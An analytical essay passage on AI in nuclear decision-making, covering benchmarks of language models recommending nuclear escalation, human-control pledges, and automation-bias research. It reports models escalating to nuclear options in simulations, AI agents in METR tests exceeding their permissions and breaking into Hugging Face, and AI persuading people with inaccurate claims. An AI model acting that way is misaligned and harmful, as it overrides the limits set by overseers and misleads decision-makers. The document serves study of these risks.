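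The models' inconsistency is a clearer problem, because identifying it does not require knowing the right answer. On average, a model gave the same recommendation in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and no escalation in another. An official who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

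Asking a model the same question several times would reveal the disagreement among its answers, and a lower temperature would probably reduce it. But consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses.

Small changes to the question have similar effects. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Aryan Shrivastava and others, who found that rewording the description of a military crisis, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. They also cite a 2026 paper by R. Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The benchmark's prompts were all in English, so its rates might not hold for a government that works in another language.

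How often the models recommended nuclear options depended heavily on which country was asking for advice. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM recommended a nuclear option in 55 per cent of its responses for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Every model except Claude recommended nuclear options most often for North Korea.

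This may reflect real strategy rather than bias. Some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack by a stronger enemy, and the models seemed to take national policies into account. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, the pattern could mislead a planner who uses a model to play the enemy in an exercise. A simulated North Korea that keeps making nuclear threats might reflect good knowledge of North Korean strategy, or just the way people write about North Korea in the model's training data.

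The pattern may not be stable either. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, also led by Benjamin Jensen, in which models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. That benchmark covered foreign policy in general and used different models, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that we shouldn't expect a ranking of countries from one test to hold in the next.

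Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of alarming language by adding one sentence saying that the situation threatened the nation's survival and another saying that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The effect on the other five models was not statistically significant. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the results don't show how much of the effect came from the threat to survival, which is the part that a catastrophe forecast would supply.

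Finally, the researchers checked whether the fixed options had forced the models into answers they would not otherwise have given. They reran 17 prompts with an extra option, "None of the above", and asked any model that chose it to propose something better. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, where they always proposed conditional cooperation. Two of the researchers then compared all 40 proposals, including those from the other subjects, with the original options. In 28 cases, at least one of them judged the proposal closest to the answer the model had usually given before. The fixed options therefore probably did not distort the escalation results very much, but the arms-control results look less reliable, because some models recorded as declining to cooperate may have been willing to do so on better terms.

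### Why the two studies' rates cannot be compared

Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 23 per cent measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how models act when they are in charge with what they recommend when they give advice. Payne's figure is the share of games with at least one qualifying action, while the benchmark's is the share of individual recommendations. The benchmark's figure also includes every nuclear threat, whereas Payne's leaves out threats below level 450.

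Counting games instead of actions can by itself produce a much higher rate of escalation. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders made about 31 choices in each. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching level 450, the chance that at least one choice in a game would reach it would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96 per cent. The actual choices were not independent, since one side's escalation provoked the other's, but 10 per cent is not far from the actual rate. Payne counts 28 choices at level 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also reached that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be only about 11 per cent of all choices.

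Both studies tested GPT-5.2. As an adviser, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its escalation responses, but as a leader it reached level 450 or higher in 64 per cent of its games. Part of this gap comes from how the two studies count, but the situations were also very different. An adviser's test ended after one answer, so holding back had no consequences. If a leader held back in Payne's tournament, its opponent could take more territory every turn until the leader lost.

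### From simulated crises to real advice

These experiments give governments good reason not to treat a language model's answer as an expert's considered view. In a crisis, the same model might recommend a nuclear threat in one run and no escalation in another. A deadline, the name of a country or an extra sentence in the prompt might also change its advice. Choosing a model that did well in one test doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.2, for example, would have seemed very restrained to anyone who had seen only its open-ended games.

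We cannot infer from these experiments how often a system in actual use would recommend drastic action. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and it would probably run on a newer model than the ones studied. Jensen and colleagues say that, for this reason, each system should have its own independent tests. The experiments also leave out the people who would receive the advice, so they do not show whether leaders would follow it or whether reviewers would notice if it were bad.

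A real system could be safer than the simulations suggest. Its operators could use a low temperature and tell it to consider de-escalation, as Elbaum and Panter recommend, and they presumably wouldn't reward it for gaining territory. But a real crisis might involve an imminent deadline, a threat to the nation's survival and officials already calling for a strike. Some of the models gave more aggressive answers under these conditions, and operators could not remove the conditions by rewriting the prompt, because they would be real features of the crisis.

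## Would a government let such a system decide?

A language model that orders a nuclear strike in a simulation has only the authority that researchers gave it. A government would have to give up the decision, deliberately or otherwise, before the same thing could happen in a real crisis. Governments are unlikely to let software start a nuclear war any time soon. It is more plausible that one would automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did. More plausible still, leaders might keep the decision but depend on software for most of what they know when they make it. Most governments that have promised to keep humans in control of the decision have promised much less about the information behind it.

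### Why leaders would keep the decision

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, now or in the future, mainly for political reasons. He reasons that leaders wouldn't let an AI system choose a Supreme Court justice, so they are unlikely to let one decide whether to fight a nuclear war, and that politicians tend to trust their own judgment. An elected leader who proposed this would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders would be even more reluctant. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order a launch.

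Singer also has two technical objections. An enemy would try to manipulate the system's input data, and developers have found it very hard to make AI that resists such manipulation. The system would also lack data on nuclear war to learn from.

Finally, Singer argues that armed forces want AI for other work. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war against Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of which they first had to find, a task AI can help with. Nuclear targeting requires less searching because the targets are mostly large and planners choose them in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

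Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, took a similar view of American priorities in a June interview (War on the Rocks, 2026). They said integrating AI into nuclear systems was "clearly taking a back seat" for now, while the Pentagon concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks.

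The political argument is strong when the leader is alive, in contact with the armed forces and has time to think. It is weaker when leaders fear that an attack will prevent them from deciding. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons without his order if an attack left no time or no way to reach him. Although he delegated to people, not machines, the example shows that leaders are sometimes more willing to hand over this decision than Singer suggests. The Chinese procurement study is also limited evidence, because a military would probably not advertise for nuclear command software.

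### What could make delegation attractive?

One pressure to let such a system decide is the lack of time. Singer estimates that boost-glide weapons, which fly about as fast as intercontinental missiles but can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the usual 15 to 30 minutes for a decision to less than ten. Satellites should still detect the rocket that launches such a weapon, so leaders might mainly lose radar confirmation and a reliable prediction of where the weapon will land.

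Singer concludes that governments should restrict these weapons. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued instead that the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack and carry out responses chosen in advance. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea and described a nuclear launch as the ultimate human decision.

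Another pressure to automate is the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces already calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command. "Automatically" might mean that officers would follow standing orders, so the law is not evidence that software would launch the strike.

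A government in this position could see automation as rational. Suppose its leaders consider an attack and a mistaken launch equally bad. Automatic retaliation would then be worthwhile if it prevented more attacks than it caused mistaken launches. If it cut the chance of an attack during a crisis from 5 to 3 per cent and added a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, the total risk would fall from 5 to 4 per cent. But the leaders would have to guess all these figures, and they might give little weight to the people abroad whom a mistaken launch would kill.

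Automation might also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. If a machine will carry it out anyway, the leader can no longer back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025), in survey experiments that asked British members of Parliament and the public about a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. The results suggested that an automated nuclear threat can be more credible than one that leaves the choice to people, and can make the other side more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because it gives aggressive states a reason to automate.

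Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, so the result may not apply to real leaders. The threat works only if the opponent believes that the machine is switched on and that nobody can stop it. A leader would have a strong reason to claim this while secretly keeping an off switch, and the opponent could not inspect the software to check. If the claim were true, nobody could stop the machine from acting on a false alarm.

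### How Perimeter reportedly worked

Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed the "dead hand", as a precedent for automating launch decisions. But according to most accounts, Perimeter was not fully automatic. Public knowledge of it comes largely from a few former insiders, especially Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, and from people who interviewed them, such as the researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman.

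They describe a system that entered service in 1985 and stayed dormant in normal times. It worked roughly as follows:

1. During a crisis, senior leaders activated the system.
2. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation and shock waves.
3. The system checked whether its communication links with the General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
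5. The officers launched special command rockets, which flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The monitoring was automatic, as was the transmission of orders once the command rockets were in flight. People activated the system and, according to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), made the final decision to launch the rockets. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a version with no human in the bunker but rejected it.

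Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, confident that the country would retaliate if the warning was real. In the earlier formula, Perimeter reduced *W*, the harm from wrongly waiting, so a leader needed to be more certain of an attack before launching immediately. But a few officers might have to decide whether to launch while cut off from everyone who could correct an error. And because Moscow kept the system secret, it could not have deterred the United States.

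It is unclear how free the officers would have been to refuse, or whether later versions of Perimeter gave them a smaller role. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed, but outsiders cannot confirm how it works today.

Even if Russia has since removed the officers, Perimeter would be a poor precedent for an AI system that acts on forecasts, because it reportedly checked for nuclear explosions that had already happened. A government willing to automate part of its response to a destroyed capital might still refuse to let software act on a 70 per cent chance of attack next week.

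### Acting on a prediction before launch

A government that could reliably predict an attack could try to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan already calls for conventional strikes on North Korean missiles that appear ready to fire. A 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use when the country's leaders judge that an attack is imminent. Neither policy requires AI, but more confident predictions could make both more dangerous. If South Korean software predicted an imminent launch, preparations for a strike could convince North Korea that it was about to lose its weapons.

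Daryl Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that using AI to track submarines and other nuclear forces could also give states more reason to strike first in a crisis. A RAND specialist quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) similarly said that new AI capabilities might convince people they would lose if they hesitated. In either case, war would become more likely even though humans still nominally made every decision.

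Researchers disagree about whether AI could make a first strike succeed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would prevent this even if the attacker had AI far more intelligent than people. If he is right, acting on even a correct prediction would be a mistake, because the enemy's surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities. But even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch.

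An enemy that disperses its missiles may only be trying to protect them. Dispersal is therefore a poor reason for a nuclear strike, even if, as supporters of early action can reply, waiting for certainty means waiting until the missiles are launched.

A president who read an AI forecast and then ordered a pre-emptive strike would probably not break any promise governments have made about human control, because a human would have made the decision.

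### What have governments promised?

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. The table gives the key words of each pledge, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty abbreviated as NPT.

| State | Wording | Where the government made the pledge |
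|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Report to the NPT review conference, May 2026 |
| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint NPT paper with the United States and United Kingdom, August 2022 |
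| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (machine translation) | Report to the NPT review conference, 2026 |
| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Arms control white paper, November 2025 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
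| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Response to a UN resolution on military AI |

All seven are political commitments that a government could change without breaking a treaty, and none gives other states a way to check compliance. According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. The major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to enforce the principle.

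The American, British and French pledges of 2022 cover the steps that inform a decision as well as the decision itself, so they would arguably prohibit sending the president a warning that software alone produced and no person checked. India's pledge mentions only decisions. Russia reserves a "decisive role" for people, which could still leave a large role for software. Britain has also promised political control, which an officer in a Perimeter-style bunker could not provide, even though he would be a human in the loop.

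Governments also disagree about the terms. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", but Russia opposes using that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. SIPRI finds limited clarity even about what states mean by "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that this phrase has historically meant that people verify and analyse warning-system reports as well as make the launch decision. A government that promises only that people will make the launch decision is promising less than the phrase used to mean.

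**The US–China statement of 2024.** *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Singer describes this as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, which is more specific than the statement's wording. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. It is still China's clearest commitment to human control of nuclear weapons specifically, since the white paper refers only to "relevant weapons systems".

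Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal 2025 has greater legal weight because Congress passed it as law. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the section makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. This wording covers how people carry out a presidential decision and does not restrict the use of AI to inform the president beforehand. Congress can question officials about compliance and can change or repeal the provision, but the provision gives foreign governments no right to inspect anything.

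*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, is the UN General Assembly's main statement on AI in nuclear command systems. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. Kimball quotes another passage, which urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

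The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations record lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

A nuclear-armed government might have voted against the resolution without opposing human control, because the text opens with the statement that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. But the resolution also called on governments to explain how they would put human control into practice, which their existing pledges do not do. Although it uses the word "demands", a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states, and this one created no inspections.

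A separate resolution on military AI more generally passed its committee vote in November 2025 by 166 to 5, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It isn't binding either. Kimball describes later UN exchanges on military AI as inconclusive.

The United States has also weakened its own declaration on responsible military AI. Kimball notes that a 2023 draft included a provision for human control over nuclear weapons, but the current version does not.

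### What changed in the autumn of 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice that autumn. After the September meeting in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. China also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

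War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and prevent accidental escalation. The comparison is fair. A channel could be useful if, for example, a faulty American warning system caused bombers to take off and Washington needed to explain the error to Beijing. But the text announcing the channel does not define an incident, and neither government has promised to report a false alarm in a nuclear system.

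The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but is even less definite, because there is no agreed text.

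Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. At a meeting in December, the 75 countries that have joined the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The nine boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

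A binding treaty would still be hard to verify, a problem that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) raises for AI restrictions in general. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show which program interprets the warning data, and a government could replace that program after the inspectors left. A government that complied would therefore struggle to prove it, and in a crisis its rivals might assume it had broken the treaty.

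### Losing control without delegating it

Most of these commitments cover cases in which a government deliberately gives software the authority to launch. People could also lose control if a system exceeded its permissions, for example by sending an order that its operators had only allowed it to draft. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that AI agents exceeded their permissions in 2026 tests, including OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. These agents were not emergency systems, so we cannot infer from the tests how likely a nuclear warning system would be to do the same.

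Reliance that grows by habit is harder to notice, because no official has to authorise it. Suppose a warning centre introduces software that summarises satellite and radar data. At first, analysts compare every summary with the original readings. After a year without a serious error, they check one in ten. Later, analysts join who have rarely worked without the summaries, and the president's briefing comes to contain only the summaries. A person still approves every report and the president still makes the decision, but the software now determines most of what the president knows about a possible attack.

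Parts of this process may have begun. Sundeep Waslekar argues in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* (2025) that the five largest nuclear powers are misleading people when they point to human control of launches, because they use AI to detect threats and select targets. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. This is consistent with Scharre and Depp, because the Pentagon can treat nuclear AI as a low priority while officers in its nuclear command use AI every day.

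Kimball expects that algorithms could also give a president a menu of possible responses to an attack. The president could choose any of them but might never learn which options the software had left out. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, partly because leaders under stress are prone to automation bias.

Singer is probably right that leaders wouldn't blindly follow AI advice that contradicts their own judgment. But an AI system may have helped form that judgment. A president who has seen only the software's assessment of an attack may agree with its recommendation and believe that the decision was entirely human.

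## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's errors?

People catch some of a machine's errors, but often far fewer than they would if they judged the evidence themselves. In the experiments below, people followed between a twelfth and two-thirds of the wrong advice, depending on the person and the task. The value of a human in the loop therefore depends on what that person can see, how much time they have and whether they are free to reject the machine's advice.

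### Two kinds of automation bias

Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. An officer who confirms a false missile alarm without checking it, or despite evidence against it, makes a *commission error*. One who overlooks a real missile because the software did not flag it makes an *omission error*.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on both in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right, so they never had a good reason to believe the aid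 over the gauges.

The session included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41 per cent. Students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65 per cent. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

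On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was actually 94 per cent. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task.

The aid still improved overall performance, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. Judged only by the average, it would be worth adopting. But a warning centre needs its reviewers mainly for the rare cases in which the software is wrong, and in those cases the aid made students perform much worse.

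### Does experience help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

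People with a little background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, these rates include all changed answers, and about half of the advice was correct, so many of the changes were improvements.

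*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later measured errors directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

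Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. Each of the 702 members of the public saw five easy images and had a four-in-nine chance of getting AI advice on each, which would produce about 1,560 trials with advice. The paper reports 1,592, so it appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

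The researchers suggest that military and AI training made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it is easier to reject bad advice if you can recognise the aircraft yourself.

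Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the advice supposedly came from a well-tested source. This is sensible, but it can also lead people to overlook the rare errors of a system with a good reputation. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Officers whose warning system is rarely wrong could make the same errors.

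### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight towards them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen instantly.

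The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry identified many contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the identification signal, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

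The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

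American investigators emphasised the aircraft's transponder. They concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story.

On 2 April, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain what the soldiers did wrong or why both batteries misidentified the jet. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

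The base rate probably made such mistakes more likely. MIT Technology Review cites a Pentagon task force's finding that Patriots shot down eight, possibly nine, Iraqi missiles. About one in five of the objects they destroyed was therefore a friendly aircraft. The task force also thought the coalition had deployed too many Patriots, because its intelligence had overestimated the Iraqi military.

Automation bias is too simple an explanation for the Tornado's loss. The crew did what the Army had trained them to do, and the British summary does not describe any contrary evidence that they ignored. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation instructs people, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology.

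Teaching crews to distrust their computers would not be safe either. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### How deference weakens a safeguard

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much deference can matter. Suppose that a reviewer who judges independently rejects 90 per cent of false alarms. Now suppose that the same reviewer defers to the machine in 70 per cent of cases, approving the alarm without a real check. The share of false alarms rejected is:

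(1 − 0.7) × 0.9 = 27 per cent

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 false alarms, approves 70 without checking, examines the other 30 and rejects 27 of them. Then 73 false alarms get through, compared with 10 if the reviewer had examined all 100 equally well. This 27 per cent rejection rate is not far below that of Skitka's students, who rejected about 35 per cent of wrong prompts.

Making the reviewer more skilled would barely help. A perfect judge who still deferred in 70 per cent of cases would reject only 30 per cent of false alarms. Halving deference to 35 per cent would help much more, because the original reviewer would then reject about 59 per cent of them.

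A second reviewer helps little if both reviewers defer to the machine in the same cases. If their mistakes are independent, about 53 per cent of false alarms will get past both. If a short deadline makes both defer to the same 70 out of 100 false alarms, slightly more than 70 per cent will get through. Skitka tested pairs in a follow-up experiment with 144 students. The second crew member helped to monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems, and the pairs did no better than people working alone on either kind of error.

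Misses are a separate problem. Someone whose job is to review alarms has nothing to review if the software overlooks an attack.

### Can a human-oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can be worse than useless. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by machines, so an agency can comply by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. Others rely on human discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

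Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. He cites a study in which London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is dangerous, but their overrides tend to keep more people in jail and increase racial disparities. Frequent overrides are therefore not proof of good review. Explanations do not reliably help either, because they can increase people's trust in even wrong recommendations.

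Green thinks such policies do harm by reassuring officials and the public that a flawed system is safe, and by shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff who had little say in its design. He would require an agency to justify a system in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval.

The reassurance of having a human reviewer becomes dangerous when it persuades a government to accept a worse system. In the worked example, even the deferential reviewer stops 27 of every 100 false alarms. But if the government accepts a system that produces twice as many false alarms because a reviewer is present, 146 get through, compared with 100 from the better system with no reviewer. The pledges of human control over nuclear weapons could have this effect, because they commit governments to involving a human without showing that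 the human can catch an error.

The Patriot inquiries only partly support Green's point about blame. The American summary of the F/A-18 case faulted the soldiers without explaining the misidentification, but the British Board criticized the software's criteria, the training and the planning. Getting public approval for a secret warning system would also be difficult, although legislators with security clearances could examine the test results.

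The main reply to Green is that better training, interfaces and accountability can make human review work. Some evidence supports training. In Skitka's follow-up, students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But the training did not reduce the number of unflagged events they missed. Telling students that they must verify every prompt had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside it.

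An interface may need to make people form their own judgement before it shows them the machine's answer. In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to identify the aircraft before receiving advice. They followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students, who received the prompts first. The tasks were too different to show whether the order was the reason, but a warning centre could test this cheaply.

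In a simulator study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked the evidence is weak proof that they did.

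These findings show that Green is too pessimistic if he means that human review can never work well. They also support his demand for evidence, because some obvious remedies, such as adding a second person or instructing people to verify, failed when researchers tested them.

### When the machine can argue

The aids in these experiments gave short prompts, whereas a language model can argue for its recommendation and answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used 18,978 conversations to test how persuasive such models are (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points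 more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which of their partners had made things up.

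The experts in the study's title were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were ordinary online participants. The study therefore does not show that AI can easily persuade an experienced warning officer. But AI's advantage over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

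The results are more relevant to a leader choosing between an AI system's advice and a human adviser's objection. An adviser who suspects a false alarm might have time to make two or three points, while the software fills the screen with reasons to believe the alarm. But the leader would probably know and trust the adviser, and they could speak face to face, advantages that the human persuaders in the study did not have. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their models to persuade, which a sensible government would not do with a warning system.

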